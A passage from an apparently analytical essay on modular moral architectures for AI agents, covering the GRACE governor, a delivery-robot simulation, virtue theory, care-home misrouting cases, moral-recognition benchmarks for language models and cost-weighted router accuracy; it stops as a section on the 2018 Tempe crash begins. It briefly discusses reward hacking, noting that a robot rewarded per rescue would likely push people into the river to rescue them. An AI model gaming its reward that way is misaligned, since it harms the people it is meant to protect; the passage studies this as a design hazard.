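Even if the module recognises every relevant fact, the system must also classify the concrete action, judging whether it is an instance of a permitted type. In the therapist example, the Decision-Making Module proposes to call a number to report the risk, and the Guard might reject the call if the number doesn't belong to an emergency service.

That check is easy, but others are not. Calling the patient's sister might count as reporting the risk, depending on what she can do about it. A call to an emergency line that nobody answers is probably not a report, but the Guard has to approve the call before anyone knows whether someone will answer. The permitted type describes a whole course of conduct, while the Guard evaluates only the next step. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that in some settings this check can be "probabilistic at best".

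Dargasz found a case of this problem in the delivery robot from her 2025 master's thesis. The robot learned its moral rules from a judge, which in her experiments was a program with fixed rules. It learned separately, from rewards, how to carry out its duties. Under the judge's rules, the duty not to push people off the bridge meant that the robot should stay off the bridge while someone else was on it. The robot was penalised only for pushing people, so it learned to walk right up to them and stop. The judge's rules also required the robot to help whoever had fallen in first, but the robot went to the nearest person. The judge kept correcting the robot's reasoning, which was already correct, and the robot ignored the corrections.

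Dargasz points out that a robot rewarded for each rescue would probably learn to push people into the river so that it could pull them out. The robot would still reason correctly that it must rescue anyone in the water. She avoided this problem by rewarding the robot only when nobody was left in the water.

### Tests on the bridge

Jahn and colleagues claim that GRACE makes agents easier to understand, correct and verify, but these claims are conceptual because they report no measurements of it. Dargasz, who co-wrote the GRACE paper, did test a reinforcement-learning prototype of the same approach, which she calls a reason-based artificial moral agent.

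The simulation was a small grid, seven squares by seven in most tests. The robot had three neural networks: one for deliveries, one for rescues, and one to predict which moves would push someone off the bridge. Dargasz trained these networks first, then had the judge give the robot feedback for 100 episodes. The robot learned both duties and the judge's ranking, which put rescuing people above not pushing them off the bridge.

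She then ran 1,000 test episodes in each of several conditions, including these four:

| Condition | Deliveries | Episodes with someone in the water | Successful rescues | Pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard map, no randomness in drowning or pushing | 1,000 | 631 | 631 | 44 |
| Duties conflict from the start, 10% risk of drowning per step | 1,000 | 1,000 | 761 | 456 |
| Duties conflict from the start, 30% risk of drowning per step | 1,000 | 1,000 | 413 | 450 |
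| Larger map with three bridges | 1,000 | 577 | 568 | 40 |

In the first condition, the robot pushed someone exactly as often as its duties conflicted, so it was doing what the judge had taught it. But those pushes were unnecessary. Dargasz compared the robot with an agent that learned a single policy from combined moral and practical rewards. That agent waited a moment for the bridge to clear. Over 1,000 episodes, it delivered every package, rescued someone in all 874 episodes in which a person fell in, and pushed nobody.

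Dargasz argues that the comparison agent had merely learned the quirks of one simulation. It had learned how long people could stay afloat, and even waited at the spot where someone was about to fall in. Dargasz considers the judge's ranking sound because the judge had no information about the drowning time or the chance that a collision would push someone in. This is a fair defence of the judge, but a less convincing one of the robot, which would rush across the bridge however likely it was to knock someone off. Dargasz concedes that ignoring probabilities is a limitation and suggests letting expected outcomes change the ranking of the rules.

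A separate limitation is that moral duties always override the delivery. In one test, a person was stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. The robot could have delivered its package by taking a slightly longer route to the person, but it went straight to them. Dargasz thinks the detour would probably have been acceptable.

None of these tests shows whether the robot can recognise morally relevant facts, because the simulation supplies them as labels. Dargasz also notes that her case for the approach assumes that statements such as "there is a person in the water" can capture everything morally relevant about a situation.

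### How separate the parts really are

The experiments provide better evidence about how the robot judges actions. On one map with two bridges, a person stood permanently on the left bridge, and the robot learned to use the right one. Dargasz then moved the person to the right bridge without retraining anything. The network that predicted pushes no longer detected the danger, and the robot pushed the person off 438 times in 1,000 episodes. The robot's rules still included the duty not to push people, but it didn't classify stepping onto the right bridge as a breach of that duty.

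Retraining only the prediction network stopped the pushes, but the robot then completed just 586 deliveries because the delivery network kept selecting the route over the blocked bridge. After Dargasz retrained that network too, the robot again delivered every package. She had seen a similar problem earlier, when a robot whose delivery network had learned its route without the moral restrictions delivered no packages in 1,000 episodes once they applied. Adding a governor to a finished agent may therefore keep it within the limits but leave it unable to do its job.

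Separate modules did make some changes easier. When Dargasz moved the place where people fell into the river, the robot kept going to the old spot and made only 99 rescues in 1,000 episodes. She retrained only the rescue network, and the number rose to 417. The single-policy agent also failed after this change, but fixing it meant recalculating its rewards and training a new agent.

The two proof-of-concept implementations of GRACE appeared as software releases in January 2026. Rbama applies the approach to reinforcement learning, and guardiance applies it to language models. Jahn and colleagues give no results from either. When they published the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026, the abstract still presented the therapist example as the demonstration.

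They are now building a full implementation. They plan to measure how much moral guidance slows an agent down or makes it worse at its task, how reliably the agent keeps to its moral limits, and how well it learns from real human overseers. The test of reliability could easily miss the problem with the patient and the cat if the testers supply the relevant facts as labels, as Dargasz did.

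## What counts as misclassification and how it happens

Testing whether a machine recognises moral situations requires correct labels to compare its answers with. People can label a photograph of a cat by looking at it, but experienced carers disagree about whether the widow's question about her husband is a matter of honesty, compassion or safety, so it has no agreed label.

Misclassification means giving a situation a label that leaves out or mistakes what matters morally in it. A label can be wrong in this sense even when no single label is right. Kantians and utilitarians will agree that the router has made a mistake if it treats the widow's question as a request for the lunch menu, but they may disagree about whether it is a mistake to treat the question as a request for information.

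### Whether the virtues can be separated

The unity of virtue, an old view in philosophy, implies that "honesty" and "compassion" are the wrong labels to sort situations by. Aristotle held that nobody fully has any virtue without practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a particular situation requires, and that anyone with practical wisdom has all the virtues. John McDowell gave a modern argument for this view in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He argued that a kind person has to know when kindness is the right response, and sometimes it isn't because it would be unfair to someone else. A person with no sense of fairness will therefore be kind at the wrong moments, and such kindness is not a virtue. McDowell concluded that the virtues are aspects of a single sensitivity to what situations require.

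If he is right, a routed design puts nearly all the difficulty in the router. To send the widow's question to the right module, the router would have to weigh her right to know against her grief, which is most of the moral reasoning the question requires.

The usual reply to the unity of the virtues is that people clearly have some virtues without others, like the brave soldier who is cruel to his family. A defender of unity can answer that the soldier's courage isn't the full virtue. This answer makes the view hard to refute but also less of a problem for engineers, who would be satisfied with a machine whose honesty was good most of the time.

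Neera Badhwar took a middle position in *The Limited Unity of Virtue* (1996), arguing that the virtues depend on each other within an area of life but not across all areas, so someone may be wise and fair at work and neither at home. This fits the idea that virtues belong to roles. We expect a nurse to keep secrets that we would want a journalist to publish. Ohlhorst, in *Virtues for AI*, describes theories on which an agent's virtues depend on its capacities and functions, so nobody expects a colour-blind person to excel at matching colours. He compares the virtues of present AI systems to the sharpness of a knife, because they serve particular purposes in particular contexts.

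Stenseke recommends building a care-home robot differently from a self-driving car, which makes sense because different roles call for different virtues. That difference between roles is a much weaker reason to separate honesty from compassion inside the care-home robot, since both belong to the same role and a single question often calls for both. On Badhwar's view, virtues related in this way need each other.

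In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) follow Aristotle in taking virtue to be the excellent use of one's cognitive abilities, so they think it improbable that engineers could develop an ethics module and simply add it to a cognitive system. They would rather build a system that can form dispositions, then put it in an environment where it can learn good ones. Their claim about morality and the rest of the mind is related to the unity of virtue but distinct from it, because a machine could have one undivided moral faculty that is separate from its other abilities.

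Berberich and Diepold make the claim only within a virtue-ethical approach, and they don't test it. But Dargasz's robot is some evidence for it. The robot's duty not to push people didn't help once its collision network failed, and hardly anyone would call predicting collisions a moral ability.

In *Intuitive ethics* (2004), the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed that people are born ready to react quickly to a few kinds of situation, including suffering, unfair exchange and disrespect for rank. Cultures then build different virtues on these reactions. Compassion, for example, builds on the reaction to suffering. If this is right, people also sort situations before they reason about them, and a machine with separate moral modules would at least resemble human moral judgment, which works.

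Researchers still disagree about whether the mind is built this way. Berberich and Diepold side with the psychologist Joshua Greene, who thinks the brain has no dedicated circuit for morality. Haidt and Joseph took their idea of a module from the anthropologist Dan Sperber. In *Modularity and relevance* (2005), Sperber placed himself in a minority of cognitive scientists who regard the whole mind as modular.

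Sperber's modules also differ from Stenseke's in that no router picks one and leaves the rest idle. Each of Sperber's modules has its own conditions for responding, so one situation can activate several, and the mind stays sensitive to context by allocating more energy to some than to others. Evidence that people have separate moral reactions would therefore support building separate modules, but not sending each situation to only one of them.

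### Proper and actual domains

Sperber's account also helps explain how modules go wrong. A module processes only inputs that have certain features, which are its input conditions. Everything that meets those conditions makes up the module's actual domain, while its proper domain consists of the things it has the function of processing. A face-recognition module, for example, has the function of processing faces, but a mask can also trigger it.

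The proper domain (P) and the actual domain (A) almost never match exactly. *The cognitive foundations of cultural stability and diversity* (Sperber and Hirschfeld, 2004) gives the example of a snake detector, which misses a snake that looks like a piece of wood and raises a false alarm at a piece of wood that looks like a snake. The misses are the items in P but not in A, and the false alarms are the items in A but not in P.

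Suppose the function of the care-home robot's honesty module is to handle situations in which someone needs a truthful answer, but the router sends it anything phrased as a question. When an annoyed resident says "What time do you call this?" to a late nurse, the remark is in the module's actual domain but not its proper one. "Nobody tells me anything about my test results" is in the proper domain, but the router will probably treat it as a complaint.

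Some mismatches arise because another creature benefits from them. Sperber and Hirschfeld describe hover flies, which are good food for birds but have evolved the yellow and black stripes of wasps. The stripes activate the birds' wasp detector, so the birds leave the flies alone. People constantly exploit each other's modules like this, since triggering a module is the surest way to get attention. A visitor who wants the robot to open the medicine cupboard could falsely say that a resident is choking. Mismatches can also happen without any intent to deceive. An actress sobbing on the lounge television might trigger the compassion module more strongly than a quietly miserable resident in the next chair.

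The distinction doesn't settle what counts as an error in a disputed case. Evolution gave the snake detector its function, but designers have to choose the honesty module's function, which requires deciding which situations call for honesty. Designers who disagree about the widow's case will define the module's proper domain differently and so count different labels as mistakes.

Hard routing, which sends the whole situation to a single module, adds a problem that Sperber's modules don't have. The router gives every situation exactly one label, which can be "no moral response needed", so the modules' actual domains never overlap, and together with the non-moral class they cover every situation. The modules' proper domains, however, can overlap and can leave some moral situations uncovered. If a situation belongs to the proper domains of both honesty and compassion, one of the two modules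 is bound to miss a case it should have handled. A moral situation that belongs to no module's proper domain still has to be assigned to a module or to the non-moral class, and either assignment is wrong. More training can't remove these errors, because they follow from giving every situation one label from a fixed list.

### Five errors in the care home

For three days running, a resident asks the robot to take her lunch tray away early. The router classifies each request as housekeeping, and the robot clears away her untouched food. A good nurse would wonder whether she was ill or had given up on eating. The router has failed to identify the situation as a moral one at all. This is an easy mistake to make because her words are polite and ordinary, and only the pattern over several days is alarming. People make similar mistakes when something familiar turns up where they don't expect it.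 Sperber imagines giving a lecture in London and immediately recognising several colleagues, but realising only towards the end that the man in the second row is his dentist from Paris.

The router can also recognise that a situation is moral but choose the wrong virtue. Suppose a nurse is undressing a resident for a shower, and the resident shouts and pushes the nurse's hand away. The router returns "danger", so the protection module makes the robot move between them and call for help. In fact, the resident was embarrassed because the door was open, and the compassion module might have made the robot close it.

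The error is harder to detect when the router recognizes only one of several relevant virtues, because its label is correct but incomplete. The widow has asked for information, so someone who checked the label against a transcript of her words would find nothing wrong. Stenseke's conflict problem begins one step later, when an agent has noticed two virtues that conflict, so ranking honesty and compassion doesn't help a robot that has noticed only one of them.

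Sometimes the robot has no suitable module. Suppose two care home residents both want it to read to them every afternoon, and whoever shouts louder gets her way. The situation calls for fairness, but the robot has no fairness module, so it may well go on using its compassion module to comfort whoever is shouting. Ohlhorst describes the same weakness in IBM's Watson, a system for diagnosing cancer. Because its developers trained it on particular kinds of medical images, it might return an arbitrary diagnosis for a photograph of the Teletubbies, and it could not detect that the picture was unsuitable. The care robot's router may have chosen the best label available, so the fault lies with whoever wrote the list of labels.

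Finally, the robot can keep a label after the situation has changed. The widow starts to cry, the router returns "distress", and the compassion module has the robot fetch her some coffee. Ten minutes later she is calm and asks, "He's dead, isn't he?" If the router ran only at the start of the conversation, the compassion module still controls the robot and may try to comfort her instead of answering. In the notation used earlier, the robot is doing m<sub>r(x₀)</sub>(xₜ), which means it responds to the current situation, xₜ, with the module chosen for x₀, the situation when the conversation began.

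Running the router again after every sentence would remove the delay, but it might make the robot change the subject in one sentence and announce a death in the next. To avoid this, the router's input needs to include the conversation history, including what the robot has said. Designers would still have to decide how much should change before another module takes over.

### Finding what matters among irrelevant details

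The best direct evidence on moral recognition in machines comes from language models. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 or early 2025. Each read short scenarios and completed five tasks: listing the morally relevant features, weighting them, explaining why they mattered, reaching a judgement and identifying what further information would help. Members of the public did the same tasks. Nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one for each task.

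In the first experiment, the researchers took 12 scenarios from published datasets. They argue that such scenarios make it much easier to identify what is morally relevant. The writer has already left out irrelevant details such as the weather and the furniture, used morally loaded words such as "steal" and "lie", and ended with a dilemma. Readers also assume that anything a short story mentions is there for a reason.

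For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues started from unpublished accounts of everyday situations. They removed morally loaded words and surrounded the relevant features with irrelevant ones. They also added answers from professional philosophers and used a new group of nearly 600 people as judges.

They analysed the choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each respondent a score β relative to the public's answers. The probability that a respondent's answer beats the public's is then

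p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>).

Converting their scores in this way gives the following results for identifying morally relevant features:

| Respondent | Beats the public's answer, published scenarios | Beats the public's answer, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
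| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Philosophers | Not tested | No significant difference |

Four of the six models beat the public on the published scenarios, but none did on the new ones, and three did worse. Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighting the features. But no model did significantly worse at explaining why its chosen features mattered or at drawing a conclusion from them. This pattern should worry designers of modular agents, because the models had more trouble selecting what to reason about than reasoning about it.

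The gaps are modest, though. Even Claude's list of features would win about four comparisons in ten. The public's answers were better than typical because the researchers selected the best of several for each scenario. They did this in both experiments, so it can't easily explain the change between them. The experiments also differed in their scenarios, their respondents and the countries their judges came from, and any of these might have contributed to the change. GPT-4o had rewritten the new scenarios before the models answered them, which may have given it an advantage. The judges were ordinary people, and their idea of what was morally relevant set the standard, which may be why the philosophers did no better than the public.

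Newer models might do better on the same scenarios, but the criticism of the published tests should still hold when the scores are out of date. It applies even more strongly to the simulations by Stenseke and Dargasz, which supplied every morally relevant fact as a label. It also suggests how a router could learn the errors above. If developers train it on tidy stories in which someone "lies" or "steals", it can learn to respond to those words, and the case of the resident with the untouched lunch contains none of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, an overview from September 2026, reports that Haas and colleagues list this problem among three main difficulties in evaluating moral competence, since a judgement may depend on many interacting considerations mixed with irrelevant ones.

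### Contexts drawn from people's judgements

A designer could derive the classes from how people judge instead of asking experts for correct labels. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) do this in *Morality is Contextual* with a system called COMETH. They wrote 300 scenarios, 50 for each of six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect someone, stealing, illegal protest, lying to offer emotional support and lying out of self-interest. Each of 101 people, mostly French or Spanish, responded to the actions in 50 scenarios with blame, support or neutrality, so each scenario received about 17 judgements.

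COMETH first uses a language model to reduce each scenario to its core action, such as "to steal". It then goes through the scenarios for that action one at a time and sorts them into contexts. If S(j) is the share of people who gave judgement j in the new scenario, and C(j) is the share in an existing context, COMETH calculates the divergence

D = Σ S(j) · log(S(j) / C(j)),

adding up the terms for blame, neutrality and support. If the divergence from the closest context is below 0.12, the scenario joins that context. Otherwise, COMETH opens a new one. It also merges contexts that have become nearly identical.

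In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night. About 18% of people blamed the farmer, 24% were neutral and 59% supported him. In the closest context, the corresponding shares were 8%, 33% and 59%. The divergence between the two distributions is about 0.06, which is small enough for the scenario to be added to that context. If 80% had blamed the farmer and the rest had split evenly, the divergence would have been about 1.5, which is too large for the scenario to be added.

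COMETH sorted the scenarios for each action into four to six contexts, grouping them by verdict regardless of the reasons behind it. One context for stealing contains both a father who takes food for his starving children and a soldier who takes rations from an enemy camp. Grouping by verdict is reasonable for predicting approval, but it would work poorly for choosing a virtue module, because the father and the soldier may need different advice.

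Chance may also produce some contexts. Morlat and colleagues set the threshold of 0.12 using artificial samples of 1,000 judgements each. By a standard approximation, a scenario with only 17 judgements would exceed that threshold by chance about one time in eight, even if it belonged to the context. Merging probably removes some of these spurious contexts.

COMETH has to predict people's judgements of a new scenario without seeing them. A language model therefore lists descriptive features of each context, such as "armed attacker" or "late at night", and checks which of them the new scenario has. COMETH learns how much weight to give each feature, picks the most likely context and predicts the most common judgement in it.

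Morlat and colleagues report that this matches the majority judgement in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% when they simply asked the same language models for a verdict. Their detailed results for direct questioning average 44%, however. The difference seems to come from replies that were not a usable verdict, which the detailed results appear to count as matches. The fairest comparison is with Qwen 80B, the one model that always gave a usable verdict. Averaged over the different prompts, its results were:

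| Action | Qwen asked directly | COMETH using Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Lying to offer emotional support | 59% | 35% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 44% | 31% |
| Average | 45% | 59% |

COMETH did far better on three actions and worse on the other three. On both kinds of lie, it did about as well as choosing at random among the three verdicts. Qwen did much better without COMETH on lying to offer emotional support, the action closest to the widow's case.

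When COMETH sorts scenarios using people's actual judgements, the most common judgement in a context matches the majority for 78% to 98% of scenarios, depending on the action. These rates are inflated because COMETH formed the contexts from those same judgements. Still, much of the drop to 59% probably comes from putting new scenarios in the wrong context, rather than from the contexts themselves. Better features might help, since features the researchers wrote by hand gave high rates for euthanasia and illegal protest.

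### Seeing virtues that aren't there

Besides missing something moral, as with the untouched lunch, a machine can find a virtue or vice where there is none. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, noticed this while studying how models move between ethical theories as they reason. Part of their test came from the virtue section of the ETHICS benchmark, which asks whether a character trait applies to a described situation. In their sample of 100 items, the correct answer was "trait does not apply" 88.3% of the time.

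GPT-5 was right on 40.0% of the items, Qwen2.5-72B on 28.3% and Llama-3.3-70B on 24.0%. A program that always answered "does not apply" would have scored 88.3%. All three models answered that a trait applied too often. GPT-5 must have wrongly marked the trait as present in more than half of the items that lacked it, even if it also missed every trait that was present. For the other two models, the share must be more than two thirds.

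Huang and colleagues warn that accuracy on such a lopsided sample doesn't measure how well a model distinguishes the two answers. Their published prompt also asks for an overall moral judgement, which is an odd way to test whether a trait applies. They also say that some scenarios don't fit a single label, and that they scored these against the benchmark's answer without defending it. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence of how a purpose-built router would perform.

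The imbalance itself is realistic, however, because most situations don't call for most virtues. Suppose one situation in a hundred calls for courage, and a detector is right 90% of the time whether or not courage is needed. Out of 1,000 situations, it will correctly flag 9 and wrongly flag 99, so 11 of every 12 flags will be false. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* defines moral competence partly as the capacity to identify morally relevant considerations. A detector lacks that capacity if it flags every situation as calling for courage, or if it flags none.

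Wording seems to influence the kind of moral reasoning a model settles on. In the same study, all three models most often ended with duty-based reasoning on the benchmark's duty items and with character-based reasoning on its virtue items. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that their method for identifying theories responds to content. The models could also be picking up the label from the phrasing of the test items.

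A separate experiment by Huang and colleagues bears on the error of seeing only one relevant consideration. They gave 100 scenarios to six OpenAI models and asked them to reason step by step. The models were right 60.8% of the time when they could draw on any ethical theory, but only 53.4% of the time when they had to stick to one. The second figure is an average over five theories, each applied to every scenario whether or not it suited the case. The drop is therefore evidence against choosing a single moral perspective without looking at the case, but a router that chose well might avoid some of that drop.

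## What a wrong assignment does

A wrong label causes harm only through what the chosen module does with the case. That harm can be great even if the module is well designed and works as intended.

### True answers to the wrong question

Suppose a care-home resident who is thinking of killing herself asks the robot how many of her sleeping tablets would be dangerous. The router classifies her question as a request for information and sends it to the honesty module, which gives her a clear and accurate answer. The protection module would have called a nurse.

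An engineer who tested the honesty module would find nothing wrong with it. Its designers promised only that it would act well in its proper domain, the situations in which someone needs a truthful answer, and they gave it no way to refuse a case. Its competence makes things worse here, because a less capable module might not have found the number.

Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, compares such failures to a mistake human experts make when a problem looks like one from their own field but works differently. Mars argues that the expert can then do worse than a novice, because the novice is unsure and proceeds carefully. He cites research in which surgeons recommended intervention far more often than internists did for identical cases.

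Mars thinks any system that routes inputs to specialised components is prone to the same mistake. If the router picks the wrong component when a suitable one exists, engineers can fix this by improving the router. But when no suitable component exists, as with the two residents who both want the robot to read to them, even a perfect router can't assign the case correctly.

Mars's paper is theoretical and reports no new experiments. If anything, the comparison with a surgeon overstates the honesty module's abilities. A surgeon knows that other kinds of medicine exist and can refer the patient, but the module has no information about compassion or protection unless its developers add it.

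The mistake can also spread to later steps. *AgentAsk* (2025), a paper on systems in which several AI agents share a task, describes how later components treat a distorted intermediate result as true and amplify the error instead of correcting it. The care-home robot might log its conversation as "medication question, answered", and a nurse who skimmed the log in the morning would see no reason to worry.

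### Why confidence is a poor warning

One might hope that the router would at least be unsure in such cases, so that low confidence could serve as an alarm. Whether it will be unsure depends partly on how classifiers calculate confidence. Most of them convert the labels' raw scores, z, into confidences with a formula called softmax:

p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub>).

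If a sobbing resident scores 9 for distress and 5 each for information and danger, the router's confidence in "distress" is 96%. The quarrel over who gets read to might score 1 for distress and −3 each for the other two. None of the labels fits it well, but the confidence in "distress" is again 96% because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores. As *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) explains, this kind of confidence shows which known class fits best, and the confidences must add up to one even when none of the classes fits.

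Evidence on how often this misleads people is mixed and comes mainly from image recognition. *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026) tested classifiers on three collections of plankton images. The classifiers identified familiar categories correctly 96% to 98% of the time. But they also gave a confidence above 90% to 28.0%, 50.4% and 38.5% of the images from categories missing from their training in the three collections.

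Other classifiers have done better. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) describes one that identifies which AI image generator produced a picture. Its developers trained it on 17 generators, then tested it on pictures from those and 10 others. Its confidence separated familiar from unfamiliar generators fairly well, scoring 0.875 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It did worst on pictures from modified versions of familiar generators, which it confidently attributed to related generators.

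Theory doesn't settle the matter either. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proved that a very common type of network can become arbitrarily confident about inputs far from its training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found that in practice, as inputs become less like the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant value and confidence tends to fall. Both can be true because the proof concerns what happens in the limit, while the later paper describes what often happens before that.

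For a moral router, unfamiliar situations that closely resemble known ones matter more than obviously strange ones. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) warns that its own measure of uncertainty may fail when an unfamiliar input closely resembles a known class. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection* reports that, on bird photographs, one classifier wrongly accepted 16.3% of all unfamiliar samples as known, but 44.2% of those for which its confidence was at least 90%.

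When the router sends a moral case to the wrong module, that module will often be a close match, because the router chose it for its resemblance to the case. The question about sleeping tablets, for example, really is a request for information. Low confidence will probably flag unusual input, such as a resident reciting Latin to the robot, but not a resident's polite question about her tablets.

### Harmless, visible and silent misrouting

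Some misrouting does no harm. For example, a lonely resident may ask what is for lunch mainly because she wants company. If the router sends her question to the honesty module, which tells her it's fish, it has misclassified the situation, but she may still be happy to have been answered.

Other mistakes are visible, meaning that someone notices them in time to correct them. When the robot steps between a nurse and the resident she is undressing, the nurse can see that it has misclassified the situation and send it away.

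A mistake is silent if the action is wrong and nobody notices. The clearest example is the resident who keeps sending back her lunch. The robot does what she asks, she thanks it, and its log shows a completed task. Whether a mistake is silent depends on the surroundings as well as the router. A nurse who checks the trays every afternoon would see the same error within hours.

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *EAIR*, using simulated business workflows run by several AI agents. They record whether the workflow broke an organisation's rule, whether the failure reached the final decision, whether something stopped it earlier, and whether the agents completed their task. They measure these separately because a workflow can finish its task and still break the rule. In their opening example, several service agents each give a customer a permitted credit, but the combined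 credits exceed the company's limit.

Their list of risks includes capability misrouting, which can arise when a system assigns work based on each agent's self-reported abilities. Suppose such a system sends a contract to a general reviewer even though another reviewer has the relevant policy. The misrouting is harmless if the generalist spots the problem anyway. If the generalist misses it, a manager who sees only the finished review may never learn that a better reviewer was available.

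The direction of an error can matter more than the number of errors. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents in which a router chooses between answering from a short summary and consulting the full record. The router made 432 errors. In 371 of them it consulted the full record unnecessarily, which added work but typically didn't make the answer worse. In the other 61 it relied on a summary that lacked what the question required, which directly affected whether the answer was correct.

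That system could easily be cautious by using the full record, which contains everything in the summary. None of the care-home robot's modules contains another in this way. Sending a case to the protection module by mistake might frighten a resident who only wanted to talk.

### Why accuracy is a poor measure of harm

Accuracy, the share of cases that a router labels correctly, counts a needless check and a missed suicide as equal errors. It also depends on which cases the testers chose. *OrchestraBench* (2026), a test of systems that distribute work among AI agents, includes a simple router that uses only surface flags attached to a request. It was right in all 16 cases where the flags matched the request's intent and in none of the 10 where they were missing or misleading, so its accuracy was 100% on the first group, 0% on the second and 62% overall. Routers that read the task description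 got all ten of the latter cases right, which suggests they weren't especially hard.

The more accurate of two routers can do more harm, even on a realistic mix of cases. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, two routers sort a care home's cases into information, distress and danger, and the harm from misrouting a case depends on its true class.

| True class | Share of cases | Cost of misrouting | Router A correct | Router B correct |
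|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 70% | 1 | 98% | 90% |
| Distress | 25% | 5 | 92% | 90% |
| Danger | 5% | 100 | 80% | 95% |

Router A has an accuracy of 95.6%, and Router B only 90.25%. The expected loss per case is the sum, over the three classes, of the share of cases times the error rate times the cost:

Loss of A = 0.70 × 0.02 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.08 × 5 + 0.05 × 0.20 × 100 = 1.114

Loss of B = 0.70 × 0.10 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.10 × 5 + 0.05 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.445.

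Router B makes more than twice as many mistakes as router A but causes well under half the damage. In 10,000 cases, A misroutes 440 and B misroutes 975, but A misses 100 dangers and B misses only 25.

The result doesn't depend much on setting the loss for a missed danger at 100. With everything else unchanged, B has the lower loss whenever that figure is more than about 11 times the loss for misrouting a request for information. If the figure stays at 100 and the other two classes keep their proportions to each other, B has the lower loss even if danger is uncommon, as long as at least one case in about 177 is dangerous.

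False alarms are a better reason to doubt it. Suppose B sends every request for information or sign of distress that it misroutes to the protection module, which calls a nurse. In 10,000 cases, the nurses would receive 475 real alarms and 950 false ones. If the false alarms led them to ignore one in seven of B's real alarms, and they ignored none of Router A's, B's advantage would disappear. The harm of a false alarm therefore includes making nurses more likely to ignore the next real one, which a fixed penalty per case leaves out.

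Some people will object to weighting mistakes by how bad they are. A Kantian may refuse to assign a number to a lie, and may not accept that enough misrouted lunch questions could outweigh a death. Ranking routers by accuracy has the same problem, because it gives every mistake a weight of 1 and so assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. A list of the mistakes in each class would let people judge them without a common scale, though they would still have to choose a router.

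A good average can also hide who bears the harm. In the plankton study, the errors didn't cancel out, because each unfamiliar category tended to end up in one or a few known classes. A sample full of young bivalves, for example, would consistently inflate the count of sea snails. If a care home's router likewise sends nearly every quarrel to the compassion module, the quieter resident will keep losing.

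### How misrouting corrupts learning

An agent that learns from its mistakes can learn the wrong lesson when the router has misidentified the situation. Stenseke's BridgeWorld simulation avoids this problem because its labels are always right, but a version with a faulty router could have it.

For example, an agent might start with a courage value of 0.3. If the router mistakes a beggar's plea for a call for help, the agent responds with courage instead of giving food, and the beggar blames it. The blame should go to generosity, but the learning system punishes courage because courage produced the response. At the simulation's learning rate of 0.1, each such mistake lowers courage by 0.1, so three of them reduce it to 0.

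If stream levels are evenly spread between −1 and +1, an agent with courage c attempts a rescue with probability (c + 1)/2. Three wrong punishments reduce the share of rescues the agent attempts from 65% to 50%, although it has learned nothing new about rescues. This example is based on Stenseke's rules but isn't a finding of his paper. He doesn't test misrouting or state how the random stream levels are distributed.

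In BridgeWorld, the change would help slightly. By the earlier formula, (1 − c²)/4, the net number of lives saved per call for help rises from about 0.23 to 0.25 as courage drops to the mean. Misdirected praise would be worse. If an agent tells the truth three times and the praise is credited to courage, its courage rises from 0.3 to 0.6. It then attempts 80% of rescues, including many hopeless ones, and the net number of lives saved per call falls to 0.16. Whether the corruption helps or harms is a matter of luck, because the lesson is unrelated to the disposition it changes.

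Meanwhile, the feedback doesn't reach generosity, the virtue that needed correcting. After three complaints about food, the agent that failed the beggars is no more generous than before. If nothing corrects the router, the agent will treat the next beggar the same way, and the feedback will again go to courage.

The damage in this example may be worse than it would be in a larger system. A BridgeWorld virtue is a single number, so every lesson affects every later decision. A courage network with many inputs could learn that calls from dry land need no rescue without changing how it responds when someone is in the water. This would limit the damage if misrouted cases looked different from genuine ones, but misrouting is most likely when they look alike.

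Router B, the safer of the two invented routers, could also give the protection module worse cases to learn from. If all the misrouted requests for information and signs of distress went to that module, up to 46% of the cases it handled under Router A would belong elsewhere, and up to two thirds under Router B. If residents complain every time the robot fetches a nurse for no reason, the module may learn to stop fetching nurses.

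The agent can be rewarded for a silent error and become more likely to repeat it. If the honesty module answers the question about sleeping tablets and the resident thanks it, the outcome network will probably classify her reaction as praise, and the learning system will reinforce the answer. The outcome network can also misclassify a reaction. A resident who says "Oh, wonderful" when the robot takes away her unfinished tea may be annoyed, but if the network classifies her words as praise, the learning system will reinforce taking the tea away.

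### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV being used as a test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the sequence of events from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

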